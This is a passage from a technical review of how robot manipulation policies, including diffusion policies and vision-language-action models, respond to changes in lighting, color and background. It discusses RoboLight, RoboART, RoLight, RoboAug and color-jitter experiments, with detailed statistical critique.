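Comparing two conditions is harder still. Under the significance test Cowling used, a fall from 7 successes in 10 rollouts to 2 in 10 is not significant (p = 0.07); the count would have to fall to 1 or 0. Ten rollouts per condition therefore give only the 12 percent chance mentioned earlier of detecting a true fall from 70 to 40 percent, and would miss even a fall from 50 percent to complete failure more than a third of the time. With 40 rollouts per condition, the chance of detecting the fall from 70 to 40 percent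 rises to 72 percent.

Researchers nevertheless usually run 10 to 20 rollouts, according to *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark. *PhAIL* calculates that measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing a policy with a 60 percent success rate from one with a 70 percent rate takes about 356 rollouts of each. Using the same starting positions for both policies can reduce the number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to distinguish policies whose success rates differ by 20 points.

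Pairing helps more if some positions are harder than others. Cowling's repeated block gives no evidence that they are, but the comparison across the two light levels does, because outcomes matched in 29 of 40 pairs and chance alone would produce about 24 matches.

More rollouts would not fix the other weaknesses. The tests at the two light levels took place on different days, and one operator, who knew the condition each time, placed the ball and judged every attempt. The result also comes from one task, one arm and one trained copy of each policy.

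### Recording and locking the camera settings

Cowling recommends reporting the camera settings along with the lux: exposure mode, gain, white balance, backlight compensation, focus, frame rate and flicker filter. These settings are easy to overlook. Both of Cowling's cameras could lower their frame rate in dim light because a function that is off by default had been switched on. The front camera's flicker filter was set for 60 Hz mains electricity in a country that uses 50 Hz. Reconnecting a camera can also reset its settings without warning.

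Cowling advises against correcting such a mistake between training and testing, because the correction would itself change the images. In *LEGS*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a change of this kind on a humanoid robot that had to carry an orange to a plate. They had trained three VLAs on simulated images matched to a camera with locked exposure and white balance. The robot succeeded in 23 of 60 trials with the locked settings and 18 of 60 with automatic ones. The lower success rate with automatic settings is in line with Cowling's advice, but a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

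A second recommendation is to compare the brightness, saturation and white balance of the test images with those of the training recordings. This would have revealed the warm colors in Cowling's normal light before the first rollout. Daylight can cause such differences, so Yang and colleagues recorded all the real-robot demonstrations and trials for their illumination-robust diffusion policy at night.

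Cowling recommends locking the exposure at the training setting to test how well the policy itself tolerates a change in light. If the demonstrations were recorded with automatic exposure, there is no single training setting, so the experimenter has to choose a typical one. Another option is to darken the image after capture, which automatic exposure cannot cancel. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) does this by halving every pixel value, both on a real robot and in simulation. With a gamma of 2.2, that corresponds to about 4.6 times less light. But the darkened image lacks the extra noise of an image taken in a dim room.

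By contrast, *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark that runs policies on real robots, deliberately leaves day-to-day changes in lighting uncontrolled, as a disturbance that a good policy should tolerate. Its evidence that VLAs do tolerate such changes is an example in which a model's planned movements stayed much the same after the researchers altered the input images by hand. The example does not measure task success. Leaving the light uncontrolled is reasonable for estimating how a policy performs in an ordinary room, provided that competing policies take turns under the same conditions. If one policy runs on a sunny day and another on a dull one, their scores will reflect the weather as well as the policies.

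## RoboLight: color, direction and intensity of light varied separately on a real robot

For *RoboLight*, Jin and colleagues built a curtained cell around a robot arm to block outside light, and lit it with eight lamps whose color, direction and intensity they could set separately. They recorded 2,800 demonstrations in the cell, then tested a diffusion policy under three changes to the lighting. They give the fullest results for stacking three cubes. The policy succeeded in 14 of 20 rollouts under its training light, 8 of 20 when they halved the blue in the light, 4 of 20 when they halved all the light, and 2 of 20 when they halved only the lamps on the right. Although the color change lowered success least in this task, they name color as the change that lowered success most consistently.

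### A curtained cell and three tasks

The cell is an aluminum frame about 2 meters long and 1.1 meters wide and high. Light-blocking curtains cover its sides and top. Eight LED bulbs form an octagon around the table. Each can produce any mix of red, green and blue, and up to 320 lux at the center of the cell. One fixed camera records the table from the side, and another camera is mounted on the arm's wrist.

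The fixed camera saves raw 16-bit sensor values, which Jin and colleagues turn into ordinary images with their own software. They use a color board to set the exposure and white balance before each recording session, so the images presumably get no automatic correction when the lamps change, unlike those in Cowling's darkened room.

A person records a demonstration by guiding the arm through the task by hand. The arm then repeats the movement under each light, running it backward between repeats to return the objects to their starting places. The movement and the objects therefore match closely from frame to frame across the recordings, while the light differs. A cube can land slightly out of place, and such errors build up, so the researchers inspect the recordings by hand.

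Each task is meant to make one property of the light matter:

- **Color:** the arm stacks a red, a green and a blue cube in that order. A cube can almost vanish under a lamp of its own color, since a red cube and a white table reflect red light about equally well.
- **Direction:** the arm hangs a dark ring on the nearest branch of a Y-shaped stand. Both throw shadows that move with the light, and the dark surfaces reduce the influence of overall brightness.
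- **Intensity:** the arm puts three silver objects in a basket and leaves three matte black ones. The silver objects have matte, glossy and metallic finishes, so their appearance changes strongly with the amount of light.

Jin and colleagues recorded 200 demonstrations under each of these lights:

| Task | Lights, with illuminance at the center of the cell |
|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | White 700 lux, red 172, green 335, blue 72, purple 95 |
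| Hanging the ring | Four sides 330 lux, front 82, rear 80, left 73, right 76, left and right together 144 |
| Sorting shiny objects | 140, 700 and 1,400 lux |

The four single-sided lights are closely matched in intensity, so comparing them would isolate the effect of direction. The colored lights differ much more in lux, but lux is a poor guide here because it weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is high for green and low for blue. The blue lamp may therefore appear much brighter in camera images than its 72 lux suggests.

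### Blending two recordings into a new light

Because light adds, two matching recordings are enough to compute what the scene would look like under a mixture of their lights. Jin and colleagues blend them frame by frame:

new frame = λ × frame under light 1 + (1 − λ) × frame under light 2

RoboLight varies λ between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The recorded movement stays valid because the arm did the same thing in both originals. This produced 196,000 new episodes, which is consistent with ten pairs of lights and 98 blends per pair for each of 200 demonstrations. Each task still has only 200 different movements, because blending changes only the light.

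The lux readings roughly fit the principle that light from separate lamps adds up. The left lamp alone gives 73 lux and the right lamp 76, for a total of 149, and the meter read 144 with both on. An equal blend of the two recordings has the right pattern of shadows but only half the light, because each recording is weighted by one half. Its brightness must be doubled to match the real scene with both lamps on.

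Averaging ordinary PNG images gives the wrong blend because their pixel values are gamma-encoded, and the error is greatest where a shadow falls in one image but not the other. Suppose a patch of table measures 0.80 under the left lamp and 0.05 under the right one, where it is in shadow. The correct equal blend is 0.425, but averaging the encoded values produces the equivalent of 0.30, which is almost 30 percent too dark. A patch lit equally by both lamps comes out correct, so brightening the whole picture can't correct the error.

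Jin and colleagues compared raw blends and averaged PNG images with real recordings under purple light, under the left and right lamps together, and at 700 lux. Only the raw blends matched the real frames closely. The paper reports no policy trained on averaged PNG images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mismatch in the PNG images would affect a robot.

Diffusion policies trained on the raw blends succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts at stacking, 16 of 20 at hanging the ring and 5 of 20 at sorting. Policies trained on real recordings under the same lights succeeded in 14, 19 and 7. The blends did slightly worse in every task, but the overall difference, 34 successes against 40 in 60 rollouts each, could easily be due to chance.

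Blending makes every new light by mixing two recorded ones, so it can't produce the shadows of a lamp in a position where no lamp stood during recording.

### Halving the blue, the right side or everything

To test robustness, Jin and colleagues trained a standard diffusion policy from scratch for each task under one lighting condition: purple light for stacking, the left and right lamps for the ring, and 700 lux for sorting. They then tested each policy under three changes to that lighting. The color shift halved the blue setting of the lamps, the direction shift halved the light from the right side, and the intensity shift halved all the light. They ran 20 rollouts for each combination of task and shift, 180 in all.

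For each cube in the stacking task, RoboLight reports the success rate up to and including that cube, and the localization error. The localization error is the distance between the cube's true position and the position the policy predicted for it when the gripper closed.

| Light | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training light | 0.80, 11.83 mm | 0.70, 13.15 mm | 0.70, 5.96 mm |
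| Blue halved | 0.80, 15.62 mm | 0.40, 21.81 mm | 0.40, 12.89 mm |
| Right side halved | 0.55, 26.89 mm | 0.30, 26.60 mm | 0.10, 15.19 mm |
| All light halved | 0.50, 24.55 mm | 0.25, 18.98 mm | 0.20, 15.82 mm |

The success rates are cumulative. A rollout that fails at the red cube also counts as a failure at the green and blue ones, so the last column is the success rate for the whole task. To find out where each shift did its damage, it helps to count only the rollouts that got as far as the cube in question:

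| Light | Red cube | Green cube, if red succeeded | Blue cube, if green succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training light | 16 of 20 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 14 |
| Blue halved | 16 of 20 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Right side halved | 11 of 20 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 6 |
| All light halved | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

The color shift caused failures only at the green cube. The red cube's result makes sense because it reflects mainly red light, which the shift did not change. The blue cube must have looked darker, and its localization error doubled to 13 mm, but that was evidently still accurate enough for a grasp. The green cube is harder to explain, since the lamps gave no green light before or after the shift. It may have been visible only by the small amount of red and blue light its paint reflects, in which case halving the blue light would have weakened an already faint signal.

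The direction shift reduced success on every cube, with success rates of 55, 55 and 33 percent for the three steps. Jin and colleagues also observe that a direction shift affects objects more evenly than a color shift, which affects particular ones. Shading may explain this, because every cube has a side that faces the dimmed lamps, whatever its color.

### Closing the gripper beside the cube

In most failures under the changed lights, the arm moved toward the cube, closed its gripper without securing the cube, and then went through the stacking motions with nothing in its grip. Jin and colleagues conclude that changes in lighting lower success mainly by making the policy misjudge where the object is.

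A gripper can still grasp an object despite small errors of this kind. If its fingers open to 80 mm and a cube is 45 mm wide, for example, the gripper can be up to 17.5 mm off center to either side before a finger comes down on top of the cube.

In the stacking task, larger errors generally went with lower success rates. In the five cases where the average error was above 18 mm, the policy completed the step in 50 to 55 percent of its attempts. In six of the seven cases below 16 mm, it did so in at least 80 percent. The exception was the blue cube under the direction shift, where the policy succeeded in 2 of 6 attempts. Over all twelve cases, the correlation between error and success at the step is about −0.7. With cumulative success rates it is only about −0.3, because those rates also count failures at earlier steps.

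Part of this correlation is built in, since a gripper that misses a cube has closed in the wrong place. An average error of 27 mm could also mean either that the arm was usually about that far off, or that it was usually accurate and occasionally went to another part of the table. Still, the averages suggest that the policy seldom lost track of the task altogether, and that when it failed, it had usually reached for a cube and missed.

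Other experiments with diffusion policies support this account. *U-DiT Policy* (2025) compared an ordinary diffusion policy with a modified one on a block-stacking task with a real arm, using five trials per light level. In weak light, the ordinary policy succeeded twice and the modified one four times. In complete darkness both failed, but the modified policy brought the gripper closer to the block, while the ordinary one was clearly off target. Yang and colleagues found that their illumination-robust encoder had the smallest drift in tracked image points under uneven light and the highest average success in their lighting tests. One would expect drifting points to accompany a misplaced gripper, although the two results together don't prove that one causes the other.

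Harsher light seems to cause a different failure. In the earlier test with the pear and the nut, Jin and colleagues recorded whether the arm reached the area of the object. In dim light, the policy trained without color jitter reached it in 39 of 40 attempts. Under the strong side light it never did, and under a blue spotlight on part of the scene it did so once in 40. It usually failed by moving straight to the plate or the peg, as if it already held the object. That policy was not a diffusion policy, and a side lamp casting strong shadows changes the lighting much more than dimming one side by half. Still, the comparison suggests that a modest change in light shifts a policy's aim by a centimeter or two, while a severe one can make it skip the object entirely.

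### The most consistent drop and the largest drop

Jin and colleagues designed the stacking task to bring out the effects of color, but the color shift did less harm there than the shifts in direction and intensity. They also report that color shifts lead to the most consistent drop, but this describes all three tasks together, and the most consistent drop need not be the largest. The two results can both be true if the color shift lowered success in every task, while the other two shifts did severe harm in stacking and little elsewhere.

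For the ring task and the sorting of shiny objects, *RoboLight* gives success rates under changed light only as bars in a chart, with no numbers in the text. Before the light was changed, the success rates were 19 of 20 for the ring and 7 of 20 for sorting. With so few successes to lose, sorting is a weak test of any shift in light. Jin and colleagues single out stacking as the task most sensitive to changes in light, although the ring task, with its shadows and dark surfaces, should have been the best test of direction.

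The stacking counts are also too small to rank color against direction with confidence. Eight successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate of 22 to 61 percent, and 2 in 20 with an overlapping range of 3 to 30 percent. The difference between the two shifts falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.06). The fall from 14 successes to 8 under the color shift could also be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the falls to 4 and to 2 are very unlikely to be (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001). Jin and colleagues warn that differences in the objects' starting positions may have influenced the results, and Cowling's repeated block showed how often individual outcomes can change between two runs under the same light.

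### What "half" means for each shift

All three shifts cut something by 50 percent, which makes them look equal in size. They aren't. Take a point on the table that receives an amount R from the right-hand lamps and L from all the others:

| Light | Light reaching the point |
|---|---|
| Training light | L + R |
| Right side halved | L + R/2 |
| All light halved | L/2 + R/2 |

The direction shift dims the scene as well as changing its shading. It removes about a quarter of the light with the ring's two lamps, and about a fifth to a quarter with the eight lamps used for stacking, depending on how many of those eight count as the right side. Some of the harm listed under direction in the table may therefore come from dimming.

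But the direction shift leaves every point at least as bright as halving all the light does. If the policy responded only to the amount of light lost, it should have done clearly better under the direction shift. Instead, it succeeded in 2 of 20 rollouts under the direction shift and 4 of 20 under the intensity shift, with similar errors for the red cube (26.9 and 24.6 mm). This is the best evidence in *RoboLight* that the pattern of light matters apart from its amount, although 20 rollouts per condition are too few to rule out that the direction shift was milder.

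By the same reasoning, the color shift seems a weaker test. It halves the blue values and, if the lamps follow their settings exactly, leaves the red values unchanged, whereas halving all the light halves both. Doing better under the color shift than under halved light therefore doesn't show that a policy tolerates colored light in general. The lamps also may not follow their settings exactly. Purple light at full red and full blue measured 95 lux, less than the 172 lux of red alone, so the bulbs probably limit their total power. If so, lowering the blue setting might have made the red brighter.

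Purple is also an unusual training light. The scene had almost no green light, so one of the three color channels carried little information when the policy learned to stack. Under white light, halving the blue would leave two informative channels unchanged instead of one, and the green cube would be easy to see. The drop in performance at the green cube may well be specific to the purple lamps.

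Halving all the light has a surprisingly large effect for a change of only one stop of exposure, which lowers the gamma-encoded pixel values by 27 percent. An equal cut did not reduce SmolVLA's performance in Zhai and colleagues' test, and a larger cut barely reduced π0.5's in Liu and colleagues' simulation. Both are pretrained VLAs, whereas the stacking policy's encoder was trained only on images of cubes under one purple light. That light was also dim already, so noise may have made the task harder.

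None of the three shifts moves a lamp. Halving the light from the right side makes existing shadows stronger or weaker but creates no new ones. The recordings for the ring task would allow a much more demanding test, in which a policy is trained under the left lamp alone and run under the right one. The two lights differ by only 3 lux, so dimming would no longer plausibly explain any loss in performance. Jin and colleagues plan to extend their test to the full dataset and to other kinds of policy.

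## Generated images used to predict failures and to train against them

RoboLight can blend only lights that the researchers have already recorded. An image generator can recolor the light or replace the tabletop in images taken under a single light. Researchers use such images to predict where a trained policy will fail and to train policies that fail less often. On a real arm, predictions from edited images were off by 10 to 19 percentage points on average. Training on generated images helped, but under strong colored light it mostly helped the arm reach the object rather than grasp it successfully. The shadows in these images were usually wrong or missing.

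### Predicting a success rate from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, introduced RoboART, a method that estimates how often a policy will succeed in changed surroundings without running the robot there. It has four steps:

1. Take images from the start of demonstrations held back from training, and have the image generator Imagen 3 edit them according to a written instruction, such as making the light blue.
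2. Generate four versions of each image and let a vision-language model choose the best one, or reject all four. This leaves 100 edited images per condition.
3. Run the edited images through the policy's own encoder and measure how far each result lies from those of ordinary training images.
4. Count the share of edited images that lie beyond a threshold. The predicted success rate is one minus that share.

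The distance for an image o is

s(o) = average of [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))] over the k nearest training images oᵢ

where φ(o) is the encoded observation that guides the denoising, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two encodings. The distance therefore depends on the policy. If the encoder ignores the table, a bright blue table gives a small distance, however odd it looks to a person.

The threshold is set so that the predicted success rate matches the actual rate in ordinary conditions. If a policy normally succeeds 65 percent of the time, about 35 percent of ordinary images lie beyond the threshold. If 80 of the 100 blue-light images lie beyond it, the predicted success rate is 20 percent. The method assumes only that failures become more common as more images are unusual, so the policy need not fail on exactly the images beyond the threshold.

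### Twelve changes on a real arm

In the real-world test, an arm had to grasp one object from a pink mat holding blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit. Majumdar and colleagues trained two diffusion policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all recorded under the same light on the same mat. One was an ordinary diffusion policy, and the other was a hybrid that used a motion planner for the long approach and diffusion for the movements near the object. Each succeeded in about 65 percent of 30 rollouts in ordinary conditions.

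The researchers then tried twelve changes: red, green and blue light; a red, green and blue mat; four added objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle); a person close to the table; and a different table height. They ran at least 20 rollouts per policy for each change, more than 500 in all. They also repeated the predictions with about 20 real photographs per condition in place of the edited ones:

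| | Hybrid policy | Ordinary diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real photographs | 20 points | 21 points |
| Rank correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An average error of 10 points is about as low as this test could show. With 20 rollouts, a measured success rate differs from the true rate by up to 9 points on average, so even a perfect prediction could appear to be off by that much. The 19-point error is about twice that.

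The method correctly predicted that a new table height would hurt the hybrid policy most. A change of a few centimeters lowered the policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person near the table made almost no difference. New light and mat colors did moderate harm, and added objects did little harm. Table height isn't an appearance change, because the arm has to move differently. Of the appearance changes, blue light and the blue mat had the worst predictions for the hybrid. Blue light hurt the ordinary diffusion policy more than the hybrid.

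Using real photographs instead of edited images doubled the prediction error for the hybrid policy and hardly changed it for the other. If the edits were the main source of error, real photographs should have reduced it. Majumdar and colleagues point out that 20 photographs give a noisier estimate than 100 edited images. Errors in the edited images may also have happened to offset errors in the detector. For the ordinary diffusion policy, the researchers had to loosen the threshold for real photographs, because the original threshold classed most of them as abnormal.

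The results also depend on the number of neighbors, k, and the number of training images used for comparison. Across the values tried, the hybrid's average error ranged from 10 to 23 points, and the main reported result comes from the best combination. Someone using the method to avoid robot trials would have no measured success rates to help choose these values.

### A blue tint is not a blue lamp

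The lighting edits resemble colored filters more than lamps. The Imagen 3 prompt specifies an extremely intense color over the lower half of the overhead image and over the whole wrist image. It also specifies matching shadows and highlights, but Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the edits do not change shadows as real lighting does. RoboART might therefore predict the effect of a colored lamp fairly well but could badly underestimate the effect of moving a lamp. None of the twelve conditions included a white lamp in a new position.

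Imagen 3 also edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added trash can may have a different shape or position in each. The edit for table height recolors the mat before enlarging the table, so the prediction for table height includes the effect of a new mat color. The method uses only the first image of each rollout, so it misses the arm's shadow moving across the objects later.

### Collecting demonstrations where failure was predicted

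Majumdar and colleagues used the predictions to decide where to collect more data for the hybrid policy. They recorded about 100 demonstrations, roughly an hour's work, under each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance: blue light, the blue mat and the new table height. They then trained the policy further on 80 percent old data and 20 percent new.

Success rose two- to sevenfold in those three conditions and two- to fivefold under the other light and mat colors, for which the researchers had collected no new data. It also rose in ordinary conditions.

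The paper shows the starting rates only in a chart, but these multiples limit how high they could have been. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so a fivefold gain requires a start of about 20 percent or less. At least one of the four other colors must therefore have cut the hybrid's success from 65 percent to about 20 percent or less, a large loss for a change described as moderately harmful.

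The improvement under untested colors suggests that the policy learned to depend less on the pink mat and the original light, and not just to recognize blue. This fits Factor World's evidence that variety in training helps. The new demonstrations helped, but the researchers did not compare them with three hours of demonstrations collected under other conditions, chosen at random or by common sense. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting which conditions to collect demonstrations in.

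### Relighting a recorded demonstration

Relighting old demonstrations would avoid even those three hours. In the experiment with the pear and the nut, Jin and colleagues tested a method for doing this called RoLight, which is separate from RoboLight. It first estimates the shape and material of everything in the opening frame: the albedo, roughness and metallic quality of each surface, the direction it faces and its distance from the camera. It then renders the frame under a new environment map, a record of how much light of each color arrives from every direction:

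new pixel = ∫ M(ω) · E(ω) · (ω · N) dω

E(ω) is the light arriving from direction ω, M(ω) is the share of that light that the surface reflects toward the camera, and ω · N is the cosine of the angle between the light and the surface normal N. The formula extends the product R × S to light from many directions and to shiny surfaces.

A video generator then applies the new lighting from the first frame to the rest of the demonstration, while the recorded movements stay the same. Estimating shape and material takes about 10 minutes, and each relit video takes another 20 seconds. The full calculation for all 61 frames of a demonstration would take 10 hours.

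Shadows are the weak point here too. The formula, as Jin and colleagues state it, has no term for objects that block the light, so by itself it produces shading but no cast shadows. They observed that side shadows were weaker in their generated videos than in real recordings. They attribute this mainly to the environment map's low resolution of 32 by 16 cells. Each cell spans about 11 degrees, so a small lamp becomes a broad, soft patch of light.

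The video generator may add to the problem. Jin and colleagues used two sets of paired videos to adapt it to robots. One varied the color and strength of simulated lights, and the other varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of whole frames. Neither included a moving lamp, so the generator had no direct examples of how an arm's shadow changes when the light's position changes.

### What the 38.75 percent measures

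Jin and colleagues compared four training sets. Two contained only the original 200 demonstrations, one with random cropping and the other with both cropping and color jitter. The other two each added 60 demonstrations, made by relighting ten of the originals for each of the six test lights. One used RoLight, and the other used IC-Light, an existing tool that relights single images from a written description.

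The tests included three everyday lighting conditions (a side light with strong shadows, a blue highlight on part of the scene, and dim light) and intense red, green and blue light at 4,600 lux. The experiment consisted of 20 rollouts for each combination of task, light and training set, plus 40 under the original light, for a total of 1,000.

The table adds the two tasks together. In each cell, the first number is how many of 40 rollouts reached the area of the object, and the second is how many completed the task:

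| Light | Cropping only | Color jitter | RoLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side light | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 19 / 8 |
| Blue highlight | 1 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 40 / 13 |
| Dim | 39 / 21 | 37 / 11 | 40 / 24 |
| Red | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Green | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 40 / 2 |
| Blue | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 36 / 1 |

The IC-Light policy never completed a task. It reached the object in 19 of 120 rollouts under the three everyday lights and in 33 of 120 under red, green and blue light.

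Jin and colleagues report that RoLight improved performance by 38.75 percent. This figure is the average of two percentage-point gains over cropping alone, one for reaching the object and one for completing the task. Reaching rose from 19.2 to 85.4 percent, a gain of 66.25 points. Completion, the relevant measure for getting the pear onto the plate, rose from 8.75 to 20 percent, a gain of 11.25 points.

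The training behind that gain also used advance knowledge of the test lights. The researchers estimated an environment map for each of the six lights and used those maps to generate the training videos. They say they aimed to prepare a policy for particular conditions, not to make it robust to lighting changes in general. The experiment therefore doesn't show how RoLight would perform under any other light.

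Training on poor generated images can make a policy worse. In dim light, the policy trained with IC-Light's images reached the object in 9 of 40 rollouts, compared with 39 for the policy trained with cropping alone. IC-Light relights each frame separately, so its videos flicker, and it preserved the scene less well than RoLight did. When Jin and colleagues compared both methods' output with real recordings under a blue lamp, IC-Light scored 0.54 for structural similarity and RoLight scored 0.74, where 1 means identical.

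Small errors in the estimated materials also mattered. With the nut in dim light, the full method completed the task in eight of ten trials. When the researchers replaced the estimated albedo or roughness with a constant, the arm still usually reached the nut but never completed the task in ten trials of each version.

### Color jitter under colored light and side light

The policy trained with jitter never completed the task under red, green, blue or side light. It reached the object slightly less often under the three pure colors (18 of 120 rollouts, 15 percent) than under the side light (9 of 40, 22.5 percent). If jitter prepared a policy for colored light but not for light from a new direction, the policy should have done better under the colors. These results therefore don't support the idea that jitter is enough for colored light, at least when the color is this strong.

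Standard jitter imitates a colored lamp poorly because it leaves a gray pixel gray, whereas a red lamp turns it red. Its effect also varied with the task. It helped the arm reach the pear only under red light, but with the nut it helped most under blue light.

RoLight's results can partly separate the effect of color from that of direction, although the colored light also came from the side. Jin and colleagues found that its images for the intense red lamp showed mainly soft light with a shifted color and missed most of the directional effect. Training on generated images raised the number of rollouts that reached the object under red, green and blue light from 6 to 106 out of 120, but only 3 of the 120 succeeded. The arm often hovered above the object with its gripper open.

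The correct color may have been enough to guide the arm to the object, while the missing shadows and highlights made the grasp fail. Jin and colleagues similarly suspect that strong reflections from the plastic pear and plate, which RoLight did not reproduce, contributed to the failures. But RoLight completed 8 of 40 rollouts under the side light, where the light's direction also mattered. The tests under colored light were probably harder because that light was extremely bright or pure.

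The two tasks also gave very different results under the side light. With RoLight, the arm reached the nut in 18 of 20 rollouts and completed the task in 8. It reached the pear only once in 20 rollouts, compared with 6 times with jitter. Generated images with weak shadows may be adequate for one object but useless for another.

### A hundred and seventy tabletops

Replacing the table is easier than relighting the room, because the software can leave the object's pixels alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, ask a person to draw boxes around the important objects in one image per task. Pretrained vision models then find the same objects in the other demonstrations and trace their outlines, along with the robot's, through every frame. An image generator draws a new background, and the software combines the two:

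new image = mask × original image + (1 − mask) × new background

The mask is 1 on the robot and the relevant objects and 0 elsewhere. During training, an additional loss pulls together the encoder's features for the same object in different images and pushes apart the features of different objects.

For their main background test, Wang and colleagues used a robot arm that had to put corn in a pot. They tried 170 table patterns that the policy had not encountered in training, in three classes:

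- 32 regular geometric patterns, such as squares and rhombuses.
- 35 structured designs, in which flowers, leaves or animals repeat in a regular arrangement.
- 103 scattered patterns, with toys, irregular polygons and other shapes in no fixed order.

The policy trained with RoboAug succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.8 percent for one trained with GenAug, an earlier method that repaints the background around the objects. Wang and colleagues give the success rates for each class only in a chart, but they report that success fell as the patterns became more intricate, and fell faster with GenAug. Scattered patterns, the most complex class, made up 61 percent of the test, so the averages are weighted toward the hardest tables.

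Scattered patterns may be hard because they contain isolated shapes that resemble objects to grasp. They also differ most from RoboAug's training backgrounds, which imitate wood, stone and composite materials. A checked cloth has strong edges, but they repeat, so no single part stands out as the corn does.

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of test patterns. In a separate test of the same corn task with only ten new tablecloths as backgrounds, RoboAug succeeded 90 percent of the time and GenAug 48 percent, so RoboAug's result on that test alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

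Across ten tasks on two kinds of robot, again with ten new backgrounds, average success was 19 percent without augmentation, 40 percent with GenAug and 69 percent with RoboAug. These tests used ACT, trained on 50 demonstrations per task, plus 250 generated ones when augmentation was used. In simulation, on LIBERO-Plus, ACT without augmentation succeeded 74.5 percent of the time with new backgrounds, and RoboAug raised this to 91.3 percent. The simulated and real tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they add to the evidence that LIBERO-Plus's background changes are milder than a real patterned tablecloth.

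In a bowl-stacking task, about five generated demonstrations for every real one worked best, and performance fell sharply above fifteen. Results also depended on the accuracy of the masks that keep the generator from painting over objects. If a mask misses the object to be grasped, such as corn, the generator paints over that object and the policy learns to grasp at an empty table. Success on two tasks was 55 percent with masks from an automatic detector alone, 68 percent with RoboAug's masks, and 75 percent with masks drawn by hand on every frame. These tests changed the background, the light and the surrounding objects together.

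### Twenty lights without any relit training images

Wang and colleagues also tested ten tasks under 20 new lighting settings. In three or four of these settings (the paper gives both numbers), the light changed color during the rollout at varying speeds. They state success rates for only one task, opening a pot and putting corn inside, in which RoboAug succeeded 75 percent of the time and GenAug 30 percent. GenAug did worst with large shifts in color temperature, strong cast shadows and rapidly changing high-contrast light. Results for individual lighting settings again appear only in a chart, so the effects of color and shadows on RoboAug can't be compared numerically.

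RoboAug never generates new lighting, but the way it combines images may partly explain its advantage. An object's shadow falls on the table, outside the mask, so the new background covers the shadow. The generated images therefore show objects without their natural shadows, still lit by the original lamp, on a separately generated table. The table may also change from frame to frame, because RoboAug chooses a new description for each image.

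These images are physically wrong, but the error may help the policy. A policy can't learn to find the corn by its shadow if the shadow is missing from most of the training images, so it should be less affected when a lamp moves. Nobody has tested this explanation. One direct test would be to paste the original shadows back onto the new tables, train a second policy on those images, and compare the two policies after moving a lamp.

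Some of the improvement may also come from the additional loss. With background, light and surrounding objects all changed, success on two tasks was 15 percent with neither the loss nor the new backgrounds, 33 percent with the loss alone, 55 percent with the new backgrounds alone and 68 percent with both. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with only the light changed. On LIBERO-Plus, where they did test light separately, the complete method raised success from 78.9 to 89.6 percent, a smaller gain than for backgrounds.

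### The right movement with the wrong force

A new tablecloth can affect a robot's behavior without making it miss the object. *ForceBand* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to predict grip force as well as movement. People demonstrated the tasks on video while wearing a wristband that recorded their muscle activity, and a network estimated the force at each fingertip from that activity. The robot had to pick up a bottle or package, squeeze it and put it down, with peak forces of roughly 3 to 19 newtons depending on the object.

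He and colleagues tested the policy with a new background, new objects, extreme lighting and added clutter. In every case, the arm followed the correct path and went through the three stages in order, but changes in background and texture could alter how hard it squeezed. The researchers conclude that the policy uses texture in the image to decide how much force to apply. It makes sense to use the object's texture, because the right force depends on the object and the policy has to judge what it is partly from its appearance, but the background should not affect the force.

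The researchers present this as an observation from example rollouts, without measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. The training images may have contributed to it. To make the human videos resemble robot recordings, they removed the person's arm from each frame and drew a virtual gripper in its place. The virtual gripper probably cast no shadow, and parts of the arm's shadow may have remained on the table. A test that records only whether the bottle ends up in the right place would miss a change in force unless the robot dropped or crushed the bottle.

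## Policies that resist colored light by ignoring color

A robot policy can pass a test under colored light by ignoring color. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a VLA with very wide color jitter, and colored spotlights in a simulator then barely affected its success rate. On a real arm, a model trained the same way could no longer distinguish a red ball from a blue one, even in ordinary light. Jitter that left hue unchanged gave similar protection without causing this failure.

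### One spotlight over LIBERO

The researchers trained SmolVLA on LIBERO, then added a single colored spotlight to the simulated scenes. The lamp always pointed at the center of the workspace from the same side, but its color, strength, height and beam width could vary. They tried random settings first, then ran an automatic search for the setting that most disturbed the arm. Each figure comes from 500 rollouts (success in percent):

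| Suite | Training | Normal light | Random spotlights | Worst spotlight found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | No jitter | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | Wide jitter | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Object | No jitter | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Object | Wide jitter | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Long | No jitter | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Long | Wide jitter | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 |

OpenVLA's success rate also fell under the worst spotlights, from 84.0 to 1.6 percent on Spatial, from 64.8 to 11.2 percent on Object and from 54.8 to 10.4 percent on Long.

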